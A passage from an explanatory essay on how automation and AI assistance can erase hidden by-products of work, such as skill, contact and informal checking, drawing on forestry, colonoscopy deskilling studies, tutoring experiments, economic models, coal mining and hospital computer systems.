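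The by-product in this example is gone even though nothing took resources away from it and the organisation has 6 more to spend than before. Stopping the machine early wouldn't prevent this loss. The recommendation system did most good when it stopped halfway, but an automatic door ends the doorman's daily contact with guests as soon as he leaves, however modest the hotel's goal in buying it.

Replacing the person could just as easily be worthwhile, because the organisation gains whenever the saving is greater than the value of the by-product. If the by-product were worth 5, it would gain 1. If the organisation could supply the by-product another way for 3 a year, it would pay 7 in total for what used to cost 10. But a student has to draft to get practice in drafting, so the cheapest way to provide that practice may be to let the student keep doing the work.

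Holding everything else fixed almost solved the recommendation problem, but it fails here for a different reason. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an attribute changes only when the robot changes it. A doorman's knowledge of the guests, however, goes out of date unless he keeps renewing it, because old guests stop coming and new ones arrive. That knowledge would decline even if the automatic door that replaced him changed nothing else in the hotel. Models of skill under AI assistance include this kind of decline.

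### Why the loss shows late

Many by-products of an activity add to a stock, such as a skill, a store of knowledge or a reputation. When the activity stops, the stock remains for a time, so at first the organisation has both the saving from the machine and most of what the old way of working built up. If, for illustration, the stock decays by 10% a year, 59% of it (0.9⁵) is left after five years and 35% (0.9¹⁰) after ten.

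If the by-product in the previous example, worth 7 a year, loses value in step with the stock, the organisation loses only 0.7 in the first year and about 4.6 in the tenth, while saving 6 every year. The yearly loss first exceeds the saving in the nineteenth year, so even managers who measured the by-product perfectly would see a gain every year until then. Without discounting later years, the total loss would not exceed the total saving until the sixty-third year.

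A slow loss is therefore harder to detect, but it also does less harm for a long time. An organisation that could rebuild its stock quickly might sensibly automate, take the savings, and bring people back later. The danger is greater if rebuilding takes decades or depends on experienced people who have since retired.

Some losses stay hidden until a particular event exposes them. A night porter's ability to handle a fire makes no difference to the hotel until there is a fire. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a fire is 5% in any year. The chance of no fire in ten years is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the porter's skill has no effect on whether fires start, ten years without a fire are equally likely whether the hotel has kept the skill or lost it, so they are no evidence that the hotel is still prepared. Meanwhile, the skill may continue to decay.

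A large organisation can shorten this wait. If a chain has 50 hotels and their emergencies are independent, the chance that at least one hotel has an emergency in a given year is about 92%. The chain could learn from it if the hotels report what happened and somebody compares the hotels that automated with the ones that didn't.

Good results on the stated objective can delay the discovery further. Between the peak in utility and the fourth row of the table, the recommendation system's proxy rises by 40% while utility falls by a fifth. Managers who see only the proxy have good reason to expand the system, and anyone who complains usually has no figures to set against the proxy's rise.

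People who remember the old way of working also leave. Staff at the Commonwealth Bank could contradict the bank's figures within weeks because they were still answering the phones. Ten years later, few of them might still have worked there, and employees who had only worked with the bot might have taken its limitations for granted.

Finally, the people who decide to automate often don't suffer the loss. One university department saves money on marking, and another teaches the students the next year. Even inside a company, accounts can conceal who is using up which assets. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that most accounting systems value equipment on a fixed schedule based on its original price. A machine that workers have maintained can therefore have the same book value as one they have abused, and a manager may have moved to another post before the abused machine breaks down.

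Holmstrom and Milgrom explain some differences between businesses in this way. Fast-food franchisees, who owned the long-term returns from their restaurants, paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and so kept most of any increase. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. According to the theory, the company avoids rewarding those managers for current sales because they might then neglect the restaurant's future value. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't exclude other reasons for paying managers a salary.

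### German scientific forestry

The political scientist James C. Scott describes a well-known example of a long-delayed loss, from forestry, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). From the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted steady revenue from timber. Foresters learned to calculate how much wood a forest contained, then replanted forests to make the calculation easier and the yield larger. They cleared the undergrowth and planted straight rows of trees of a single age and species, often Norway spruce.

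Villagers noticed the loss immediately, because they had used the old forests for grazing, food, firewood and medicines, none of which counted in the timber accounts. According to Scott, the loss to the foresters took about a century to become clear. The first crop of spruce grew very well, which he attributed partly to the rich soil the old mixed forest had left behind, but later crops did worse. He relied on the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30%.

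On this account, the mixed forest produced fertile soil as a by-product, and the spruce plantations drew on that fertility until it ran down. The story's close fit with the theory is a reason to check the figures.

Foresters had received warnings about pure stands. Pretzsch (2005), in *Diversity and Productivity in Forests*, quotes early arguments on both sides. In 1804 Georg Ludwig Hartig, one of the founders of forestry science, recommended converting mixed stands of conifers and broadleaved trees into pure ones as soon as possible. In 1828 Heinrich Cotta called the wish for pure stands everywhere a harmful prejudice, arguing that mixed forests grew better, suffered less from insects and storms, and supplied a wider range of timber.

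Foresters also knew that forests did more than produce wood. In 1867 the forester von Hagen drew attention to their diversity and their value for protection and recreation. The rules for sustainable planning still left these benefits out because, as Pretzsch explains, foresters widely believed that sustained timber production would fulfil all the other functions automatically. They therefore saw no need to give these benefits an objective of their own.

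Later measurements went against Cotta's claim about growth. German and other European research stations set up long-term experimental plots from the 1870s onwards, and on many sites pure Norway spruce produced far more wood than any mixture. Pretzsch gives the example of a site where pure spruce would produce 800 tonnes per hectare and pure beech 480. An even mixture would produce 640 tonnes, 20% less than pure spruce, unless the two species helped each other grow. He found no case in which they helped each other enough to make up such a difference. For a state that wanted timber, spruce was often a good choice.

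Those comparisons don't settle whether a second or third crop of spruce grows worse than the first. In 1923 the forester Eilhard Wiedemann reported that many such crops in Saxony were growing poorly and looked unhealthy. Researchers have since blamed insects, air pollution, monoculture and intensive forestry. In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, the forestry consultant Julian Evans concluded that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites.

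*Biological Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations* (Evans, 2001), a working paper for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), reviewed the question again. Its chapter on yields, *Evidence of productivity changes*, reports that later investigations did not confirm an extensive decline in Germany, and that European forests were generally growing faster than they had 50 years earlier. Plochmann's figure of 20 to 30% may therefore describe some badly chosen sites, but it is not reliable for German spruce as a whole. Both reviews rest largely on one expert's judgement, so they don't independently confirm each other.

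Faster growth doesn't prove that the plantations left the soil unharmed, either. FAO attributes it to more carbon dioxide in the air, nitrogen in the rain, better planting stock and the end of harmful practices such as raking up fallen leaves and needles. In *Changes of Tree and Stand Growth*, Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues attribute the changes in growth to deposition from the air and climate change, not to forest management. Extra nitrogen could have hidden a loss of fertility that would otherwise have slowed the trees' growth. To find out, foresters would have to compare soils and growth under different kinds of forest that had received the same rain.

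Plantations in other countries provide clearer evidence that yields can fall, and that the fall doesn't have to be permanent. In South Australia, the second crop of radiata pine grew about 30% less than the first. Foresters began to report this in the early 1960s, and researchers traced it mainly to harvesting and ground preparation methods that removed organic matter and let in weeds. Foresters changed these methods and planted better stock, and the second and third crops now grow substantially better than the first. Studies of Chinese fir reported that yields fell by about 10% from the first crop to the second, and by up to a further 40% in the third. Some of the researchers blamed the loss of nutrients and soil after burning rather than the tree.

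In Swaziland (now Eswatini), Evans measured three successive crops of pine on the same land. On most of it he found no decline, and in the later figures the third crop had 11% more wood than the second. A smaller area with phosphate-poor soil lost yield between the first crop and the second, but not afterwards. This was an intensive monoculture, so growing one species repeatedly doesn't always exhaust the land. Workers left branches and other debris on the ground after felling, which conserved the kind of organic matter that South Australian foresters had been removing.

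Losses in forestry take a long time to show partly because records are poor. FAO notes that foresters rarely keep records from one crop to the next, that measurement methods change, and that the exact location of old plots is often uncertain. Real losses are therefore easy to miss. The comparisons that exist can also exaggerate losses, because researchers usually began them where somebody was already worried, and managers of healthy plantations had no reason to look.

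Cotta's warning about insects and storms now looks stronger than his claim about growth. Germany's national forest inventory found that the country's stock of spruce fell by 17% between 2012 and 2022, to just over 1 billion cubic metres, according to Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025), which describes how climate change is altering the forests. The stock of pine grew over the same period. The decline in standing spruce doesn't support Plochmann's figure, which was about how fast successive crops grow. It is closer to the example of the fire, in which a weakness does no visible harm until conditions change.

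A mixed forest might have lost less. Pretzsch describes how a hardier species can take over the light, water and space that a damaged one leaves, so the forest recovers some of the lost growth. We can't tell from the inventory figure how much wood this would have saved, or whether it would have made up for two centuries of lower yields. Pretzsch's own data come closer to an answer, since they include 33 plots of spruce and beech, grown both separately and together, with records going back to the beginning of the twentieth century.

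## Practice that builds and keeps skill

People often build skill as a by-product of doing their work. An operator who adjusts valves in a chemical plant learns how the process behaves when something starts to drift. If an automatic controller takes over the valves, the operator no longer gets that practice.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied process operators, argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the old routine, because something unusual has already gone wrong and there may be little time. The operator needs more skill than before but no longer does the routine work that maintained it. Bainbridge concluded that an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after years of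 monitoring an automated process.

Watching the machine is poor practice. Bainbridge cited research in which people couldn't pay attention effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. An operator who has only been watching also has to work out the plant's state before she can act, whereas someone who has been controlling it by hand already knows it.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator helps with known faults, but nobody can program it with unforeseen ones. She also thought that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. The most reliable systems might then need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least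 practice from real failures.

This was mainly an argument from the psychology of skill, and it didn't show how much skill people lose or how quickly. Two studies of colonoscopy have since tried to measure the loss.

### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the camera's video and marks anything that looks suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

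Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported the Polish results in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then used it for only some examinations, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. After adjustment for measured differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31% (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

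Something other than lost skill could explain part of this fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that it was unclear whether the centres had assigned all the later unassisted patients at random. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. The share of patients who were women fell from 62% before to 55% after, which should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it, because the doctors found adenomas more often in men. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the doctors may have been missing mostly the less dangerous growths.

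Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Norway's national registry uses this measure instead of the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require a laboratory result.

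The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio for the last period compared with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), so there was no clear sign of deskilling. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell back to 36.3% without it. Their higher final rate partly reflects who did the examinations, since three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer in that period. After adjustment for this, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), so these doctors showed no clear lasting gain or loss of skill from using the software.

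The Polish and Norwegian results are less contradictory than they look. Their intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so an odds ratio of 0.8 would fit both. That ratio would lower the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate from 28.3% to about 24%, a loss that would matter to patients. The studies also measured different outcomes. The Polish study counted adenomas, which a laboratory can confirm, while the Norwegian doctors judged polyp size by eye. And the Norwegian odds ratio of 0.93, unlike the Polish one, is not adjusted for differences between patients.

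The studies also differed in when they tested doctors. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software has gone. A brief loss would have been hard to detect in their trial, because each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations in the final period, and those examinations were practice. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. If they had been paying little attention to its boxes, they would not have come to rely on it much.

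Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used the software. In Poland, anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the six-point fall. In Norway, the less experienced doctors' final examinations came on average about two years after they joined the trial, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial also can't show whether never-skilling occurred, because we don't know whether these doctors would have become better by training without the software throughout.

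Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held up over three years, though ordinary learning complicates that result too. Sánchez (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that it doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm from reliance is. That seems right for colonoscopy. The Polish result is a good reason to test doctors without the software, but it is too uncertain to predict how much skill doctors at other hospitals will lose.

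### Learning with an assistant

Experiments on learning can randomly assign people to work with or without AI, which removes many of these difficulties. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with their usual books and notes. A second had a GPT-4 chatbot that would answer anything, and a third had a version that followed teachers' instructions to give hints and withhold full solutions.

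The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. On a later exam taken without help, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while those who had received hints did about as well as the students without AI. The hints prevented the harm, but the gain in practice scores didn't carry over to the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both versions excellent.

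Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar pattern among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster. On a later quiz on concepts, reading code and finding errors, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Programmers who asked the assistant conceptual questions, or adapted its suggestions by hand, tended to keep their understanding, while those who simply delegated the work did not. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able ones may have chosen the better methods.

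Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested whether people could be steered towards those better methods without limiting what the assistant would do. In August 2026, 704 adults in Britain practised ten fraction arithmetic problems and then took a six-problem test without help. One group had no AI. The others had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave the answer only on request. Some also received a short message after each problem that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. Others earned ten points for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, but only one point if they had requested the full answer. A final group had both the messages and the points.

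| Group | Average score in practice | Average score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant only | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant with messages | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 78% | 64% |

The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test (odds ratio 1.51). Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points changed either outcome. Losing points had no real consequences for participants, so a reward with money attached might work differently.

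The results only weakly support the fear that the assistant itself would do harm. The assistant-only group scored three points below the group without AI, but with about 140 people in each group and scores this spread out, that difference could easily be due to chance. People in the assistant-only group requested full answers for only 18% of the problems, and most never requested one. The adults had also presumably learned fractions at school, so the experiment tested how well they refreshed a skill more than whether they could acquire one.

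In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that 194 physics students at Harvard learned more, and in less time, from an AI tutor at home than from a well-run interactive class. Every student learned one topic each way, and the tutor was designed around the same teaching methods as the class. The students took the tests soon after the lessons, so we don't know how long the advantage lasted. Maier and colleagues also cite research in which AI-written hints in mathematics produced gains comparable to those from hints by human tutors.

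These findings are consistent if learning depends on who does the difficult part of the exercise. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue that people build ability by attempting something, failing and revising, so a tool that does all this for a learner takes away the practice she needs. The ordinary chatbot in Turkey could supply finished solutions, while the Harvard tutor kept students working through the steps themselves. This is still an interpretation, because the studies also differ in their subjects, students and software.

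An assistant can also teach something false. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *mis-skilling* for acquiring a flawed ability that looks like real competence. It cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than they were with no explanation, and the students' confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. A student who has learned to read scans wrongly has no warning that she lacks the skill, whereas one who never learned may at least know that she can't read them.

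### How more help can lower output

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or a few weeks, and the longest followed people for a few years. Economists use models to work out what might happen over a career. In the model from *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), better AI helps every worker at her current skill level but can still lower average output in the long run.

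In its simplest form, a worker with skill *s* receives AI assistance *a* and adds effort *e*. These combine into a total input:

*x* = *e* + *s* + *a*

Output rises with *x*, but each further unit adds no more than the one before and usually less. Effort has a disutility of γ per unit, so the worker keeps adding effort until another unit would bring in less than γ. The input at that point is *x*\*. Her effort is then *x*\* − *s* − *a*, or zero if skill and assistance together already exceed *x*\*.

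If her skill never changes, a better AI can't lower her output. Up to *x*\*, the AI replaces her effort unit for unit and her output stays the same. Beyond *x*\*, she makes no effort and her output rises as the AI improves.

Aouad and colleagues then let skill depend on effort. Suppose there are only beginners and skilled workers. In each period a beginner becomes skilled with probability λ, which is larger the more effort she makes, and a skilled worker slips back with probability μ. In the long run the numbers moving up and down must balance, so the share of workers who are skilled settles at

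λ / (λ + μ)

The figures in this example are invented. Each unit of input produces 2 units of output until input reaches 5, and 0.8 units after that. Workers count each unit of effort as a loss of 1 unit of output, so they aim for an input of 5. Beginners have a skill of 0 and skilled workers have 10. A beginner's yearly chance of becoming skilled is 2%, plus 10% for each unit of effort, and a skilled worker's yearly chance of slipping back is 10%.

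| AI assistance | Beginner's effort | Share of workers who are skilled | Beginner's output | Skilled worker's output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 84% | 10 | 14 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 69% | 10 | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 17% | 10 | 18 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 17% | 14 | 22 | 15.3 |

When assistance increases from 3 to 5, beginners produce as much as before and skilled workers produce more. But average output falls by about a fifth, because beginners stop making any effort and few become skilled. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. A company that tested the better AI for a month would see skilled workers produce more but would miss the fall in average output, because its workers' skills would hardly have changed yet.

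Once assistance passes 5, beginners are already making no effort, so further improvement in the AI raises output again. At 10, average output is the highest in the table, though very few skilled workers remain. The loss of output in this example is therefore temporary if the AI becomes much better. How much it matters depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone will need those skilled workers for something else.

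The dip occurs only if a beginner's chance of becoming skilled responds more strongly to the AI than output does, and if skills fade fast enough. If skilled workers in the example became unskilled again at a rate of 1% a year, average output with assistance at 5 would be 15.3, compared with 13.9 without AI. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect less trouble with basic skills that people rarely forget, and more with advanced or newly learned ones, such as using the programming library in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. The dip also disappears if workers learn at a fixed rate regardless of effort.

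The model's most doubtful assumption is that AI always replaces effort. The Harvard students worked hard with their tutor, and the messages in Maier and colleagues' experiment led people to do more of the work themselves. A tool that gets people to put more effort into the hard part of a task would raise λ, and the model would predict more skilled workers.

### Who pays for practice

If practice lowers output today and raises skill later, someone has to bear the lost output. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI outperforms its worker but sometimes fails, leaving her to do the job alone. The firm chooses what share of the work to route through her. A larger share lowers today's output, because she is slower or less accurate than the AI, but keeps her ready to take over when the AI fails.

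Let π be the probability that the AI fails, γ the rate at which an idle worker loses skill and φ the rate at which an active one learns. (This γ is unrelated to the cost of effort in the previous model.) Her skill holds steady if the share of work that passes through her is

γ / (φπ + γ)

Singh and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.3 for γ and 0.5 for φ. With these values, the firm must involve the worker in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. The formula expresses Bainbridge's argument that real failures give the worker practice, so when failures become rare, the firm has to supply nearly all of the practice deliberately. The exact figures depend on assuming that people learn most from a system that sometimes works and sometimes fails, but Singh and colleagues show that the same tendency holds under a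 range of other assumptions.

The firm, however, has less reason to pay for her practice as the AI becomes more reliable, because it values her skill only for when the AI fails. If the AI fails in one case in a thousand and failures do little harm, the firm may be right to let her lose the skill. That decision is harder to defend when a rare failure can injure someone outside the firm, because the firm may not have to pay for all the harm.

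Skilled workers can also leave. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a firm in a competitive market won't pay for training that is useful to every employer, because the trained worker can demand a higher wage or go elsewhere. The worker then has to pay, usually by accepting lower wages while she learns. Singh and colleagues find that workers' ability to change jobs reduces the firm's spending on practice when workers give little weight to how much skill a job will give them. One firm may also invest in training while its rival recruits its trained workers.

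If workers care a lot about their future skills, firms can attract them by offering practice. A firm whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn and the firm can cheaply bring them up to a useful level. But a firm competing for workers has reason to favour people who are already almost as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and further skill is worth more to them in the labour market. Singh and colleagues prove this reversal only for part of the skill range and under particular assumptions about wages, and they don't test it on real firms. If they are right, employers will be least willing to pay for beginners to practise.

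Employers and professional bodies can protect practice. Singh and colleagues mention requiring workers to complete a minimum number of cases without AI before they may use it, and asking them to commit to a judgement before consulting it. They also report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before turning to AI. A profession-wide rule has an advantage over one firm's policy because no employer can save money by leaving the training to its competitors.

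### Where the next experts come from

Beginners have traditionally helped experts in return for part of their training. A junior lawyer checks documents and a surgical trainee holds instruments, and both learn by working beside someone more skilled. Automation can end this arrangement without replacing the expert, if it lets her work without a junior's help.

In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane, who studies work and technology, described how surgical trainees in American hospitals got less practice in robotic surgery than in open surgery. In open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a trainee takes part throughout the operation. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and can control all the instruments herself. Letting the trainee take over makes the operation slower and riskier, so many trainees mostly watched. They could finish their training with permission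 to operate with the robot but little ability to do so.

A minority of trainee surgeons became competent by methods that their hospitals didn't officially approve, which Beane called shadow learning. They specialised in robotic work early and neglected some of their general training, spent many hours with simulators and recordings, and operated with less supervision than the rules intended. Their success shows that determined people can find ways to practise when the usual route closes, but only a few managed it, and their methods may have put patients at risk. A surgeon fully controlled the robot in these operations, so a machine doesn't have to be intelligent to take away beginners' chances to practise.

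Enrique Ide, an economist, modelled the same problem for a whole economy in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). In his model, young workers acquire knowledge that is hard to write down by working with experts. Automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately, but it leaves the next generation less skilled and with less to teach the one after it. Ide roughly estimates that this could lower annual growth in American income per person by between 0.05 and 0.35 percentage points. Over 30 years, that would leave incomes about 1.5 to 10% lower than without the effect. The range is wide because nobody knows how much entry-level work AI will take over, and the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how people learn.

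Ide also considers AI that gives beginners the knowledge they would have got from an expert. This can make up part of the loss, but it can also weaken beginners' reasons for learning through experience. The outcome depends on how much of an expert's knowledge a machine can pass on. A surgeon can write down the steps of an operation but may not be able to describe how tissue feels when it is about to tear.

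The Norwegian doctors could get back into practice by working without the software, but a profession that stopped training beginners 20 years ago might have nobody left to teach new ones.

### Skills that can go

People don't need to keep every skill they have. Engineers once calculated with slide rules, and few can now use one. They lost little, because calculators are more accurate and cheap enough that anyone who worries about a failure can carry a spare. Students can now spend the hours that slide rules used to take on learning something else. Many of the skills that AI replaces may turn out to be like this.

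The slide rule was easy to give up partly because engineers still understood the calculation and could notice an absurd result. A skill is more valuable if people use it to judge the machine's work, or if they need it to learn something else. A student who never learns fractions will have trouble with algebra even if she always has a calculator, because algebra uses the same operations on symbols. A school could reasonably let students stop practising long division but still require them to learn fractions.

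The argument for accepting some deskilling in colonoscopy is that patients benefit from what the doctor and the software find together. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. That eight-point gain is larger than the six points the Polish doctors lost when working alone. If a hospital used the software for every patient, its patients could be better off even if its doctors had become worse at finding adenomas without it.

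However, the comparison is less favourable than it looks. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some doctors in such trials may have already become worse at unassisted examinations through using the software, which would make its benefit look larger than it is. Gains have also been less reliable in routine practice than in the trials. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software, and a three-month trial at Stanford found detection rates of 40.1% with it and 41.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital with results like these would have no gain to offset a loss of skill. According to Zhou, the Stanford unit did not continue using the software.

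## Contact, checking and refusal by the people who did the work

A skill belongs to the person who practised it, but some by-products of work benefit other people straight away. A clerk who types in insurance claims may mention to a colleague that claims from one town have doubled. She may correct a date that can't be right, or refuse to send a letter she thinks is unlawful. A program could type in the same claims without a mistake and do none of these things. A test of the clerk's unaided skill wouldn't detect the loss, because she may be as able as ever but no longer sees the claims.

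### Coal mining

Before machines arrived in British coal mines, small groups of miners took responsibility for the whole job of getting coal and largely managed themselves. Mechanisation brought longwall working, in which a much larger team worked along a single long coal face. Managers gave each man one task and left the coordination to supervisors. Trist, a psychologist who had studied the mines for the Tavistock Institute in London, called this supervision coercive in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981).

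A longwall team aimed to complete one production cycle every three shifts. Men on one shift undercut the coal with electric machines and broke it up with explosives. On the next, fillers shovelled the coal onto a conveyor and propped up the roof. After them, pullers moved the conveyor forward. Each shift had to work with whatever the previous one left.

*Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised part of the 1963 book by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall teams that worked the same seam at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology. The "conventional" team had 38 men in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. The "composite" team had 41 men who shared their pay equally, swapped tasks and shifts, and organised the work themselves.

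Management paid the conventional team's cutters by the yard and its fillers by the ton. The cutters didn't mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out, and the fillers gave little thought to how their roof supports would affect the pullers. The pullers left old supports lying where the cutting machine had to go. The men who had to do the additional work had no reason to object, because management paid them extra for it. This work took up about a quarter of the team's time at the face.

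| | Conventional team | Composite team |
|---|---|---|
| Face time spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Shifts missed for any reason | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |

The composite team produced more partly because it had a thicker layer of coal. The conventional team produced 67% of what its face could have produced, and the composite team 95%. The conventional team also had worse haulage, partly because managers kept taking men off maintenance to help faces that had fallen behind.

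These were only two teams, and nobody assigned the men to them at random. The teams also differed in several ways, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from shared pay and how much from swapping tasks. But both teams used the same machines, so the machinery alone probably didn't cause the conventional team's trouble. Managers could have kept the cutting machines and let the men go on organising themselves.

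This took decades to come to light, and then did so partly by luck. By 1949 it was clear that something was wrong in the newly nationalised coal industry. Productivity wasn't keeping up with mechanisation, about a fifth of the workforce was absent at any time, and miners were leaving for factories. That year Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Tavistock, revisited the Yorkshire pit where he used to work. Better roof control had let miners work a new seam, the Haighmoor, along shorter faces, and they had revived the self-managing groups used before mechanisation. Absence and accidents were low and output was high. Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper on the longwall method made the problem widely known.

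Managers had lacked a comparison. Trist and colleagues report that people in the industry considered the conventional team's output normal for the conditions and the composite team's unusually good. If every mine had lost the same benefit, the loss would have looked like an ordinary difficulty of mining coal.

### The film room

An X-ray film could be in only one place at a time, so doctors who wanted to see one often had to walk to the radiology department, where they could talk to the radiologist. The Baltimore Veterans Affairs Medical Center removed the need for the walk in the 1990s, when it replaced film with a picture archiving and communication system (PACS) that showed images on computers around the hospital.

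The gains from filmless imaging were easy to measure. Reiner, Siegel and colleagues (1998), in *Impact of filmless imaging on the frequency of clinician review*, found that doctors looked at images more often after the change. Of the doctors surveyed, 98% reported easier access, and on average they estimated that the system saved them 44 minutes. *Impact of filmless radiology on frequency of clinician consultations with radiologists* (1999) reported that face-to-face consultations fell by 82% for ordinary X-rays and by 44% for cross-sectional scans, although the hospital was producing more images than before. Consultations fell mainly because the new system made images so easy to reach.

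The better the system worked, the less reason doctors had to visit the radiologist. This loss didn't come from a software fault or from moving resources away from consultation. During a visit, a doctor could explain a worry about a patient that might not fit on a request form, and the radiologist could point out something the doctor hadn't asked about. Paper flight strips similarly give air traffic controllers a chance to notice what a colleague is dealing with.

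The Baltimore figures are counts of conversations, though, and don't show whether patients came to harm. Many doctors had presumably gone to the film room only because the film was there. Consultations fell less for cross-sectional scans, which are often harder to interpret, so doctors may have kept making the visits that mattered most to them. But they couldn't have known which visits would reveal something unexpected.

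Contact can also move elsewhere. A trade-press report, Health Imaging's *Study*, described research in which digital images let doctors contact radiologists more often and get second opinions when needed. The radiologists studied became less like solitary experts and more like members of a clinical network, though many took about four years to get used to digital images. Baker, who chaired radiology at New Jersey Medical School, proposed moving radiologists' workplaces closer to the doctors they advised, which would restore chance conversations without bringing back film.

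The Baltimore researchers detected the change within a few years because they had counted consultations before and after it. A hospital that recorded only access to images and time saved would have found nothing but improvement.

### Ordering drugs by computer

When a doctor writes a prescription by hand, a nurse or pharmacist may misread it. Hospitals introduced computerised physician order entry to prevent such errors. Doctors type their orders into a system that can check doses and send the orders straight to the pharmacy.

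The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial system throughout the hospital in six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues expected it to reduce deaths. Their paper *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (2005) compared deaths among children transferred from other hospitals for specialist care in the 13 months before the change and the five months after. The death rate rose from 2.80% (39 of 1,394 children) to 6.57% (36 of 548). At the earlier rate, about 15 children in the later group would have died. After adjustment for other factors linked to mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before the change (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

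Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, summarised two problems with the new ordering system. Doctors spent more time entering orders and less caring for patients, and drugs reached patients later because they were now in the pharmacy instead of at the bedside. The Pittsburgh doctors also reported that doctors and nurses used to gather around a critically ill child on arrival, but with the new system one doctor often had to leave the group to type orders. Before the change, staff could prepare orders while a child was travelling to the hospital. The new system didn't accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered.

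A nurse who hears an order at the bedside can object immediately, or start preparing the drug while the doctor is still talking. Nobody had listed these benefits among the functions of a handwritten order. In an emergency, a more accurate order could be worse for a child if it came too late.

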